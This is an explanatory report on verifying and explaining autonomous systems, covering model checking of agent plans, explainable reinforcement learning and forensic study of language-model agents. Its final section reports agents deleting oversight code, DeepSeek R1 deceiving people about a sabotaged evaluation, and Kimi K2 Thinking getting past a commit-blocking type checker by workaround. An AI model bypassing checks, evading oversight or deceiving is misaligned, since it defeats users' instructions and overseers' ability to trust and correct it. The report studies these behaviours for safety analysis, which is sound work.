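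An operator who expected the drone to land on the lawn might not know about the camera report, might not know that the agent had a plan for avoiding people, or might think that "Approach" took priority. Each misunderstanding would end the dialogue at a different point. Dennis and Oren assume that the agent's trace is a correct record of its own execution, so if the operator and the agent disagree about the agent's plans, the operator is wrong. If they disagree about whether anyone was on the lawn, the operator may be right, in which case the dialogue has revealed a false belief in the agent.

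Research on which explanations people prefer is limited. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two user studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mentioned the goal of an action. For some actions, mentioning the conditions that had allowed the agent to act (the guards) helped. One of the research teams suspected that people liked the goal-based explanations because they were longer and more detailed. A trace contains both goals and guards, so designers can offer either, but these studies are too small to settle which to show first.

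### Asking before the system acts

Luckcuck and colleagues' main example is a wheeled robot that patrols a nuclear waste store. It measures radiation at a series of waypoints and has to keep a set distance from the storage drums. If it skips waypoint B and goes to C, an operator can ask why, and the robot can reply that its sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B. It can also display the camera image so the operator can check whether the obstacle is real.

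A nuclear inspector might want to ask about something that has not happened, such as why the robot can't go to waypoint X. The software would then do a "dry run", in which the agent evaluates the instruction without moving the robot. If X is too close to a drum, a guard would block the relevant plan, and the software would give that guard as the reason. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet implemented this design when they described it, and they expected that existing agents would need changes before they could do dry runs.

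A dry run tests one instruction against the agent's current beliefs. The same robot might agree to go to X if its map put the drum a metre further away. To cover every instruction and every combination of beliefs, engineers write down a requirement and use a program to search for violations.

For safety, the basic requirement is that the agent never selects an action it believes unsafe. The earlier formula, B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ, expresses this through beliefs about what will eventually follow. Gwendolen's verification tool, AJPF, checks what is stored among an agent's beliefs, which suits a simpler version:

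□(B unsafe(a) → ¬A a)

The box means "at every moment", B means "the agent believes", and A a means "the agent's last action was a". For the park drone, one instance is □(B occupied(lawn) → ¬A descend(lawn)).

### How a program model checker finds a counterexample

Model checking compares every possible run of a system with a requirement. Fisher introduces it with a short program that sets x to a random whole number from 1 to 4. While x is not 2, the program adds 1 if x is too small and subtracts 1 if it is too large. The requirement is that x eventually equals 2. There are four possible runs:

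- 2
- 1, 2
- 3, 2
- 4, 3, 2

The checker searches for a run that breaks the requirement, in this case one where x never equals 2. There isn't one, so the requirement holds. If someone deleted the line that adds 1, a run that started with x at 1 would keep it at 1 forever. The checker would return that run as a counterexample, which a programmer could use to find the fault.

AJPF does this with the agent's actual program instead of a simplified model. It extends Java PathFinder, which runs Java programs on a modified virtual machine. When a run could continue in more than one way, the machine follows one branch, records the choice, and later goes back to follow the others. Meanwhile, another component checks each run for the forbidden pattern.

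Engineers list the sensor reports that the agent could receive, and the checker explores what happens when each report arrives and when it doesn't, so it doesn't need a model of the park. This covers cameras that work, cameras that miss people and cameras that report people who aren't there.

Working through the park drone's plans by hand in the same way soon produces a counterexample. The drone reaches the lawn, the camera detects nobody, and the agent selects "Descend". A person then walks onto the grass. The agent now believes that the lawn is occupied, and its last action was "Descend", so the formula is false.

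The agent did not choose an action that it believed unsafe, because the report came after the choice. The formula is stricter than the sentence it was meant to express. But the counterexample also exposes a real omission, since none of the four plans stops a descent when someone walks underneath. An engineer could add one and check a further requirement:

□((B occupied(lawn) ∧ A descend(lawn)) → ◊A climb)

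Whenever the agent learns during a descent that the lawn is occupied, it must eventually (◊) climb. This requirement is too weak for a real drone because "eventually" sets no time limit.

If both sites are occupied, no plan applies, so the agent takes no action and satisfies the original safety formula while the battery runs out. Engineers therefore also need to require that the agent eventually does something useful, such as landing or alerting an operator.

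Sometimes every available action is harmful. Fisher describes an aircraft that is certain to crash but can still choose between a school, a field of animals and a road. Its agent treats harm to people as worse than harm to animals, and harm to animals as worse than damage to property. An agent with no safe option can still meet the requirement, which is that every other available choice must cause harm at least as serious as the harm caused by its own choice.

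### What engineers have verified

*Verifying Autonomous Systems* reports checks on three kinds of system, all written in Gwendolen and verified with AJPF.

| System | Requirement | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Robot searching for earthquake survivors | If it believes it can leave an area, it believes that it has found a person or that the area is empty | None about whether its sensors are right |
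| Robot lifting rubble | If it receives a message that someone is trapped, it eventually believes that the person is free | Whenever it intends to free someone, it eventually believes that the rubble is clear |
| Satellite | If it believes it has left its path, it eventually intends to return | None about whether the return succeeds |
| Satellite whose thrusters may fail beyond repair | Eventually it either always believes it is on its path or has told ground control about a problem | None that every fault is repairable |
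| Unmanned aircraft | It follows three of the Rules of the Air, as far as its own beliefs go | None about whether those beliefs are right |

These requirements mostly concern what the agents believe and intend. If the search robot's sensors can't detect a survivor under the rubble, it may leave them behind and still satisfy the requirement.

Failed proofs were also useful. Engineers found several bugs when they tried to prove that the satellite would always eventually return to its path. In one, a request to move somewhere else arrived while the satellite was recovering from a broken fuel line, and the satellite tried to go to two places at once. A test would have exposed this only if someone had thought to send the request during the recovery.

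The aircraft had to turn right when another aircraft approached head-on, make its turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and taxi only with permission. Fisher notes that the rules are ambiguous and can conflict, since two aircraft might meet head-on near an aerodrome. Human pilots can settle such a conflict by judgement, but someone must settle it in advance for a program. The formal version limits the left-turn rule to turns made for navigation, so an aircraft can still turn right to avoid a collision.

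The agent in Fisher's account of the aircraft work had 36 plans, which covered taxiing, take-off, simple navigation, avoiding other aircraft and landing. Fisher says AJPF generally takes "minutes and hours" to run, while tools such as Spin and NuSMV, which check a model of a program, take seconds. AJPF is slower partly because its virtual machine runs on another virtual machine. But it checks the code that will fly, so engineers don't have to show that a separate model matches that code.

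### Choices, outcomes and size

A proof about an agent's choices can hold even when the system crashes, because it doesn't establish that the agent's beliefs are true. Both Amazon crashes in Oregon would have been consistent with a proof that the software never cut the motors unless it believed the drone had landed. Engineers have to test the sensors separately and confirm that the control layer carries out the agent's commands. For the satellite, they assumed that a command to go to a path would eventually bring it there, and left proving this to other methods.

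Requirements can allow for some sensor faults. AJPF could check, for every combination of reports, that an agent never cuts the motors because of a single sensor, but this check would not help if two sensors failed in the same way.

Someone also has to think of the right requirement. Suppose the Uber car's emergency rule had been a plan in a rational agent, and engineers had required the agent to brake as soon as it believed a collision was imminent. The checker would have returned a run that violated this requirement because of the one-second delay. But Uber's designers had added the delay on purpose, so they would have had little reason to write a requirement that forbade it, though an outside assessor might have. The proof would still not have covered the perception software that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions.

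The number of runs grows quickly with the number of facts an agent can receive. The park drone's agent uses five facts: whether each site is occupied, whether each is in reach, and whether the drone is above its target. That gives 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations each time it reads its sensors, and 32³ = 32,768 sequences over three readings. Ten more yes-or-no facts would multiply the combinations at each reading by 1,024. A checker can explore a state just once even when many sequences lead to it, but the growth still limits how large an agent it can handle.

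Fisher told Muehlhauser that his answer is to keep the agent small. This makes the proof feasible, but it can also leave decisions outside the proof. Safe2Ditch, for example, compares sites with a scoring formula. If engineers put that formula in the control layer and passed the agent only the name of the best site, the agent would be easy to verify, but the control layer would already have made the most important choice. How useful a proof is therefore depends on which decisions the designers leave to the agent.

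Yes-or-no beliefs keep the agent small, but they are a simplification, since a camera program may be only 60% sure that a shape on the grass is a person. The designers have to choose a threshold for "occupied", and a proof about the agent assumes that threshold is right. For future work, *Verifying Autonomous Systems* proposed a probabilistic requirement that the agent never choose an option it believes is more likely to end badly than its other options. Fisher noted that tools could not yet fully verify requirements that combined probabilities, time limits and beliefs about other agents' goals.

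The published checks also left out agents that learn or devise new plans. If the park drone's agent added a fifth plan during a flight, the proof for the original four would not cover it. A new check that takes hours would be too slow for a drone with a failing battery.

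## Questioning controllers learned by neural networks

Unlike a rational agent, a learned controller has no written plans for a model checker to search. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a learned controller from Project Bluebird, a research partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and the British air navigation provider NATS. In simulation, the agent recommends turns and altitude changes that keep aircraft apart and close to their planned routes. Its policy is a neural network with only about 8,320 parameters.

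A list of the network's weights, the numbers it stores, would not tell an air traffic controller why the agent recommended a left turn. Each neuron in the hidden layers multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes on the total if it is positive. The network uses the same weights for every recommendation, and none is labelled as a rule such as "turn when two aircraft converge". The developers trained the agent by reinforcement learning. They defined a reward, a number that scores each step of the agent's behaviour, and a training program adjusted the weights over many thousands of simulated runs to increase the total reward.

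An investigator would usually start with tests that need only the network's inputs and outputs. If the reason for a decision is still unclear, she can use methods that need the network's training setup or its internal values.

### Changing the input

Suppose a car's network turns each camera image into a braking score, and the car brakes when the score is above 0.5. One sunny afternoon it brakes for a pedestrian whose shadow lies across the lane. In this invented example, the score depends on how clearly the pedestrian appears (p) and how dark the shadow is (s), both on a scale from 0 to 1:

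score = 0.3p + 0.6 × min(1, 2s)

The second term stops growing once s reaches 0.5. The investigator doesn't know the formula, but she can edit the image, run the network again and read the new score.

| Image | p | s | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Brake |
| Pedestrian removed, shadow kept | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Brake |
| Shadow removed, pedestrian kept | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Drive on |
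| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | Drive on |

The car braked because of the shadow and would have done so even if the pedestrian had not been there. Braking was the right decision that afternoon, but on an overcast day, with no shadow, the car would not brake for the same person.

A counterfactual test like this shows whether a feature made a difference in one situation. The result can mislead if the edit changes more than the investigator intended. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call such an edit a "fat-hand" intervention. If she deletes the pedestrian in a driving simulator, the simulator will probably delete the pedestrian's shadow too. If the car was braking for the shadow, the score still drops to 0, and she may wrongly conclude that the car brakes for pedestrians.

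Covering the pedestrian with a grey patch has a different drawback. The image no longer resembles a real scene or the network's training data, so the network's response may reveal little about how it behaves on the road. Atrey and colleagues recommend changing the state of the simulated world instead and having the simulator render a consistent image. The investigator could move the sun to shift the shadow out of the lane, or simulate an overcast sky. Clouds also darken the whole image, so she could be more confident in her conclusion about the shadow if both changes had the same effect.

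If a network has memory and the investigator edits several images in a row, an earlier edit may still affect the network's response to a later one.

### Saliency maps

The investigator has to suspect the shadow before she can test its effect by removing it. A saliency map can help her choose what to test by marking the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The simplest kind is made by calculating how steeply the output changes with each pixel. Another is made by blurring one small region at a time and measuring the change in output, and a third by masking whole objects.

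The map can still miss the feature that matters. In the braking example, the slope is 0.3 for the pedestrian but 0 for the shadow, because the second term has stopped growing by s = 0.8. The map therefore highlights the pedestrian but not the shadow.

Blurring may not reveal the shadow's effect. If it reduces p from 1 to 0.5, the score falls by 0.15, but if it lightens the shadow from 0.8 to 0.6, the score stays the same. Masking the entire shadow would expose its effect, but only if someone had listed shadows among the objects to mask. An investigator who expects the car to brake for pedestrians could easily take the highlighted pedestrian as confirmation.

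Atrey and colleagues found that researchers often drew conclusions from such maps without testing them. They collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation for the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some of the claims were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

They then tested three hypotheses of this kind on agents trained to play two Atari games, using versions in which the team could set the position of every object. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a well-known account, agents learn to make a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it, and the saliency map did highlight the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it faded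 when the team shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

The second game was Amidar, in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The team altered the display in four ways:

- resetting it to zero at intervals
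- changing it to random numbers at intervals
- fixing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

When the displayed score was changed, the agent earned less reward, usually because it died earlier. This showed that the agent depended on the score. The size of the loss varied with the change, but the score's saliency hardly varied, so it gave almost no indication of which changes would harm the agent's play.

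The researchers' last hypothesis was that the agent avoided enemies by identifying those close to it, because nearby enemies had seemed more salient. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't establish explanations. The Breakout and enemy experiments measured changes in the maps rather than in the agents' play. They undermine the practice of inferring an agent's reasons from a saliency map but don't settle whether the Breakout agent aimed at tunnels.

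Some later researchers chose other methods. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, objected that heatmaps can be spurious and hard for passengers to understand, so he generated explanations in words. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, avoided saliency maps because these can depend on subjective interpretation, and instead examined and edited the network's internal values.

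Project Bluebird is exploring networks with an attention mechanism, which would show how much weight the policy gives to each aircraft. Attention maps need the same tests as other saliency maps. Nine of the 46 claims that Atrey and colleagues collected were based on attention maps, and none of the nine came with an experiment.

### Splitting the predicted reward by goal

Someone who asks why a car braked may want to know what it stood to gain. Many reinforcement-learning agents predict the total future reward for taking action a in situation s, written Q(s, a). If the reward is a sum of components, the agent can learn a separate prediction for each. An investigator can then compare two actions on each component c:

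Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) shows the predictions as "reward bars", one per component for each action. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives figures for an agent playing the game Gopher, with one component for the gopher and one for the ground.

| Component | Left | Left and fire | Difference |
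|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.882 | 0.486 | +0.396 |
| Ground | 0.683 | 0.730 | −0.047 |
| Total | 1.565 | 1.216 | +0.349 |

If an agent chooses between these two actions by their totals, it moves left without firing. The gopher is the reason, since firing has a slight advantage when only the ground is considered.

This answers a why-not question in terms of goals but leaves out what the agent detected. For the braking car, the bars might show that braking greatly reduced the predicted penalty for collisions. They would look the same whether the network predicted a collision from the pedestrian or the shadow.

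An agent's reward predictions also don't show when it expects the reward, as *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) points out. Agents usually discount later rewards. The Gopher agent multiplies a reward by 0.95 for each step of delay, so a prediction of 0.6 could mean a reward of 0.6 now or a reward of 1 in ten steps (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). The paper proposes splitting the prediction by time.

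*DriveZero* (2026), which presents a method for training driving policies, shows how to split a more complicated reward. Part of its reward is the product of six scores between 0 and 1, which cover lane crossing, position in the lane, kerbs, comfort, time to collision and speeding. If comfort scores 0.2 and the rest score 1, the product is 0.2, so the car can't make up for harsh braking by staying in its lane. A fixed rule divides this product among the six criteria. Adding one component for reaching the goal and one for serious events gives eight components, which sum exactly to the original reward. However, the shares depend partly on the rule, because a product can be divided into a sum in many ways.

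The split also covers only what the designers rewarded. *DriveZero* leaves traffic-light violations out of the reward and reports them separately, so if the car stopped at a red light, no component would represent the light.

Some systems don't use the predictions to choose actions. *DriveZero* uses the eight components to train its critic, the part that predicts reward, but still trains the policy to increase the single total. The air traffic agent has separate networks for its policy and its critic. Splitting the critic's predictions can show which goals training encouraged, but the policy may respond to something else in a particular situation.

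The critic might still be useful while the system is running. The Bluebird case study suggests that a sudden drop in predicted reward could alert the supervising controller. It cautions that a low prediction doesn't mean the agent will fail, so engineers would first have to compare predictions with outcomes. If the designers gave too little weight to a rare danger, the agent could make the same mistake repeatedly without any drop in predicted reward.

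### Copying the policy into a decision tree

An investigator may want rules she can read and check, as she could with a rational agent. One option is to train a decision tree to imitate the network. A tree is a series of questions, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle, that ends in an action.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER for doing this:

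1. Run the network and record each situation with the action it chose.
2. Train a tree on these examples.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached.
4. Add these examples to the others, train a new tree, and repeat.
5. Keep the tree that performs best in testing.

Running the tree matters because a small mistake can lead it into situations that the network never encountered. VIPER also selects training examples according to how much a wrong action could cost:

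weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected reward if the network continues as usual, and the last term is the expected reward after the worst available action. The two may be almost equal on an empty road but differ greatly just before a collision, so the tree gets more training on the decisions that matter most. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to get a perfect score in the game Pong, compared with 7,967 for an earlier method without the weighting.

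Trees are much easier to check than networks. Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs could move from a given situation before the tree's action changed. This took under three seconds for each of five situations. A leading verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds to do the same for a neural network in four of the situations, and reached its one-hour limit on the fifth.

They also built a simplified version of Pong in which the player faces a wall. The tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test runs, but a logic solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Adding one rule to the tree fixed this, and the solver then proved that the tree would never lose.

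The original network did not fail from that starting position, but Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether it failed from others. Neither the fault nor the proof applied to the network, so the proof is useful only if the tree replaces the network.

If the network stays in control, the tree serves as an explanation of it, and that explanation may be false. Researchers usually measure fidelity, the share of situations in which the tree and the network produce the same action. Suppose engineers record 1,000 images from the braking car: 480 show a pedestrian and a shadow, 500 show neither, and 20 show a pedestrian without a shadow, under an overcast sky. If the tree can test only for a pedestrian, it will learn to brake whenever one is present. It matches the network on 980 images, a fidelity of 98%, but in the other 20 the network fails to brake for a pedestrian.

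High fidelity doesn't guarantee good performance either. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one policy copies the expert's action at all but one step yet earns nothing, while another disagrees with the expert almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in Atari games. One copy matched 82.9% of the original agent's actions but played badly, while another matched only 54.7% and outperformed the original. The second copy might be a good replacement for the original agent, but it is a poor explanation of that agent's decisions.

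Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, also checked the original networks, as well as the decision trees trained to copy them. Five to seven simulated drones searched for targets on a 20-by-20 grid while exchanging messages. The trees matched 97.9% of the networks' actions, so over a 200-step run they would make about four different decisions per drone. A model checker found that the trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety, and calculated a 0.3% chance of collision, below the 1% limit. In simulations of the original networks, results for the verified safety properties differed from the trees' by less than 0.6 percentage points.

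The simulations are important because the verification depends on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave. Farooq and Iqbal calculate that, in the worst case, errors across the 21 pairs in a group of seven could add 1.68 percentage points to the collision probability. They write that the total would remain well below 1%, but the added error alone would exceed 1%. Simulating the networks for seven drones gave a collision probability of 0.38%, which supports the safety claim for the simulated grid more directly than the proof does.

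These trees had about 1,800 decision points at one depth setting and 4,200 at another. A person can trace the path to a single action, but few could hold the whole policy in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises this objection to large VIPER trees. Smaller trees are easier to follow, but *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that they tend to perform less like the original network.

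For some control tasks, a shallow decision tree can replace a neural controller. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a tree that kept the original controller's 100% success rate. It also suggests using a tree to plan a car's path and a neural network for perception, so that auditors could verify exactly why the car braked. As with a rational agent, they could verify which rule the tree applied but would have to test the perception network separately.

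### Reading and editing the internal values

To find the network's own reasons, an investigator has to examine its activations, the numbers that its neurons produce for a particular input. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a chosen feature from these numbers. For each possible answer k, it multiplies the activations g by a set of learned weights wₖ and adds the results:

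lₖ = wₖ · g

The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. If it can predict from the activations of the car's network whether a pedestrian is present, the network contains that information but may not use it for braking. To test whether it does, the investigator can alter the activations that represent the pedestrian and see whether the decision changes.

Bush and colleagues applied this approach to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Earlier researchers had noticed that the network solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move. This suggested that it was planning ahead, although nobody had programmed it to.

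For each square, the team trained probes to predict whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the puzzle image alone, so the network must have worked out much of this information itself. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

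As the network ran, it also extended the routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and replaced some that were heading for a dead end with longer ones that worked. When the team made the player stand still for five steps, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately.

Bush and colleagues tested whether these internal plans affected behaviour by designing puzzles with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its weights for a direction to the activations for a square at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made similar-sized edits using random probes.

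| What the edit redirected | Layer | Success with trained probes | Success with random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The player | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The player | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| A box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better than the random edits, which is good evidence that the network used the plans. But the random edits also succeeded in around 30% of cases in most of the comparisons. Without the random edits, a researcher might have taken any change of route as proof that a probe had found the plan.

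Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a similar network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found they could read much of the plan without probes. The network's internal state consists of 96 channels, each with a value for every square. In 59 of them, a high value generally meant that the player or a box would later leave that square in a particular direction. Removing the stored long-term information from these 59 channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Removing it from the other 37 reduced the share by 10.5%, while removing it from 37 chosen at random from the 59 reduced it by 41.3%.

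They also found the weights that extended a route from one square to the next. The network had trained on 10-by-10 puzzles, but strengthening these weights by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 one. They had used their explanation of the mechanism to predict how a change would affect behaviour, which is strong evidence that they understood part of it. They still couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

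Sokoban suits this kind of research because its rules are fixed and each part of these networks' internal state corresponds to a square on the board. The researchers could therefore guess which concepts to look for and where. In a car, a probe for pedestrians would not reveal that the network was responding to a shadow if nobody had thought to look for that.

### Driving models that describe their decisions

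Some driving models generate text as well as driving commands. A passenger can understand "braking for a pedestrian" much more easily than a heatmap or activations. But if a model learned to write such sentences from human descriptions of driving, it was trained to produce sentences that people would consider appropriate. The braking network could learn to write "braking for a pedestrian" while still depending on the shadow.

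An investigator can test the sentence with the same edited images. If she removes the pedestrian and the car still brakes, the pedestrian was not necessary for the decision. If she removes only the shadow and the car drives on, the shadow was necessary and the sentence omitted it. Some models write their text before choosing an action, so she can also change the text and see whether the action changes. Researchers use this test on language models too.

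Omeiza instead generated explanations from a separate, tree-based model. It predicted which of four actions a vehicle would take, with 75% accuracy on test data. When its prediction is wrong, its rules can't explain what the vehicle did. He also ran a driving-simulator study with 39 people to measure the effect of such explanations on how safe they felt. That is relevant to whether people accept the technology, but it doesn't test whether the explanations are faithful.

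### Choosing a method

| Question | Method | How it can mislead | Possible use in a safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this feature change the decision? | Counterfactual test | The edit changes something else or creates an unrealistic image | Supporting or rebutting a claim about behaviour in stated conditions |
| Which features should we test? | Saliency map | It can miss the decisive feature and invite a convenient story | Finding possible defeaters, but not supporting a claim alone |
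| Which goal favoured this action? | Reward splitting | It omits unrewarded goals and may describe the critic rather than the policy | Checking the priorities set by the designers |
| Can we state the policy as rules? | Decision-tree copy | It can differ from the network in rare but dangerous situations | Proof about the controller if the tree replaces the network; otherwise a source of hypotheses |
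| Does the network hold this information? | Probe | The network may not use it | Limited support until an edit confirms its role |
| Does the network use this information? | Activation edit | Any large disturbance may change behaviour | Evidence about an internal mechanism, given a comparison with random edits |
| What can we tell a passenger? | Generated description | It can be plausible and false | Informing users; evidence of reasons only after testing |

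The choice also depends on who is asking. The Bluebird case study describes a hypothetical supervised trial in which the air traffic agent advises a human controller. The controller would need a reason within seconds, in the terms used for ordinary clearances. Engineers investigating a strange recommendation could spend longer examining the reward components and the critic's predictions.

If the braking car's safety case claimed that it brakes for pedestrians in daylight, the image without the shadow would be a reason to doubt that claim. Repeating the test in a simulator under an overcast sky could rebut the claim. The developers might retrain the network with more overcast scenes. Retraining can change every weight, so they would have to repeat the counterfactual tests on the new network. Any tree or probe made for the old network would no longer be reliable evidence.

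## Finding out by experiment why a language-model agent acted

An investigator who suspects that a self-driving car brakes for shadows can edit the image and run the network again. She can test a language-model agent the same way by editing its instructions and files, and she can find possible reasons to test in the agent's transcript. Some researchers call this work model forensics when it follows an alarming action. They mainly want to know whether the action was a mistake or misalignment, meaning a knowing violation of the user's intent.

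### From one run to a comparison of rates

*Model Incrimination* tries out a simple protocol in six environments where models behave alarmingly. The investigators read the chain of thought for hypotheses about the cause, then test these mainly by changing the environment. In more detail, an investigation goes like this:

1. Reproduce the action. The investigator restores the situation from saved records and runs the agent many times to find out how often it acts this way.
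2. Read the transcripts and list the reasons that could explain the action.
3. Work out what each reason predicts, and look for a change to the situation on which the predictions differ.
4. Make that change and leave everything else alone.
5. Run the agent many times again and compare the rates.
6. Report the reasons that the results have not ruled out.

The investigator compares rates because a model can respond differently to identical input. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier research that identified this variability as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. The investigator can learn how often the agent deletes its oversight code in a given situation and what raises or lowers that rate, but she can't be certain the run that prompted the investigation had the usual cause.

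Suppose the agent deletes the code in 40 of 100 reruns. In some transcripts the agent mentions that the code slows the program down, and in others it mentions that the code reports the agent's actions. The investigator could speed the code up, or replace it with an equally slow component that only tidies old files.

| Change | If the agent removes slow code | If the agent is escaping supervision |
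|---|---|---|
| The oversight code runs fast | Deletions become rare | Deletions continue |
| The slow component only tidies files | Deletions continue | Deletions become rare |

If the agent deletes the fast oversight code in 6 of 100 runs and the slow file-tidying component in 38, slowness explains most of the deletions, but the 6 deletions of the fast oversight code still need an explanation.

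To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, she can compare it with its standard error. For rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, this is:

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For 40% and 6% it comes to 5.4 percentage points, so the 34-point difference is far too large to be chance. Detecting a change in a rarer action takes more runs. If a change cut an agent's rate from 13% to 6.5%, she would need roughly 320 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it.

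Changing one element is difficult when the agent uses live websites. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural tests for AI systems, describes how Cherep and colleagues intercepted web pages before they reached a shopping agent and altered details such as prices and ratings. State-of-the-art agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to every detail the researchers varied.

When a run has many steps, the investigator also has to find out which one mattered. She can rerun the agent many times from different points in the transcript and count how often it still deletes the code. Researchers call this resampling. Suppose the deletion came at step 64. If the agent deletes the code in 5% of continuations from step 32 and 80% from step 48, something between those steps made a large difference. If the rate rises in one jump, she can find the step in about six rounds by halving the interval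 each time.

Investigators can also remove single sentences from the reasoning text and resample what follows. In one environment from *Why did my model do that*, a set of related case studies, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 deceived people about a sabotaged evaluation. The investigators traced the deception to the model's tendency to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that they had written into its context. According to a reader's comment on the case studies, removing sentences about the model's identity lowered the deception rate from 46.9% to 33%. These sentences therefore contributed to the deception, but most of it had some other source.

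Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated much of this work in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. Their program, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each prompt and flags unexpected behaviour. An investigator agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each with an edited prompt, and a separate judge scores how well the results support the proposed explanation. In one case, Google's Gemma model made a coding error because the names of two parameters misled it, so renaming them should prevent the error.

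With 30 responses per prompt, a rate near 50% has to change by about 25 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so this design can miss causes with smaller effects. Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured rates as reliable data but not the explanations, because a language model writes them and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

### Kimi and the type errors

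One of the best-documented investigations concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The investigators gave it a small job on a software library. It had to set up a type checker, a program that finds places where code uses the wrong kind of value, such as text instead of a number. The checker would run whenever someone tried to commit a change (save it to the project's history) and would block the commit if it found errors. The model also had to add a marker file and commit it.

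The library already contained many type errors, so the checker blocked the commit. Kimi could fix them all, or it could violate its instructions and get the commit through some other way. It chose a workaround in 13% of runs.

The model's reasoning text often described fixing the errors as a lot of work, and sometimes described the model's own approach as more proper than the user's. This suggested laziness, a tendency to choose whatever takes less effort. But the model might also have misunderstood the job and concluded that it should leave the old errors alone.

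If the amount of work caused the workarounds, they should become rarer when there are fewer errors to fix. When the investigators reduced the number of errors, the workaround rate fell smoothly. This result supports laziness as the explanation but doesn't rule out a misunderstanding, because a model might reasonably assume that a user who asks for a marker file would welcome five small repairs but not five hundred.

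The investigators therefore asked Kimi about the case as if someone else were doing the job. If Kimi had misread the instructions, it should have replied at least sometimes that the errors should stay, but it never did.

How much this proves depends partly on how many times they asked. If a misunderstanding caused every workaround and affected the answers just as often (13% of the time), ten correct answers in a row would still have a 25% chance (0.87¹⁰), but thirty would have only a 1.5% chance (0.87³⁰). The strength of the evidence also depends on whether a model applies its judgement of a described case to its own work. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a later model, Kimi K3, never chose a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 83 of 120 coding episodes. The third-person answers show that Kimi K2 Thinking could work out what the user wanted, but not that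 it did so before choosing the workaround.

Asking the model about its own action is even less reliable. The same reader's comment describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. The model called this legitimate 80% of the time when the investigators asked about it in the same conversation, but never when they asked in the third person. An investigator who had asked only in the same conversation might have concluded that the model had honestly misunderstood.

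Even if Kimi used the workaround out of laziness, that would be misalignment only if it knew that the user would disapprove. A model that knew might try to hide what it had done, so the investigators let Kimi choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would reveal it. They compared runs that contained a workaround with runs in which the model had fixed every error, because a model might prefer narrow reviews for innocent reasons. Kimi did not choose the narrow review more often after using a workaround.

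The investigators concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but said they could easily be wrong. Kimi might have recognised the choice as a test or found it confusing. It might also have been willing to take a shortcut against the user's wishes but not to cover it up.

### How much a failed search for concealment proves

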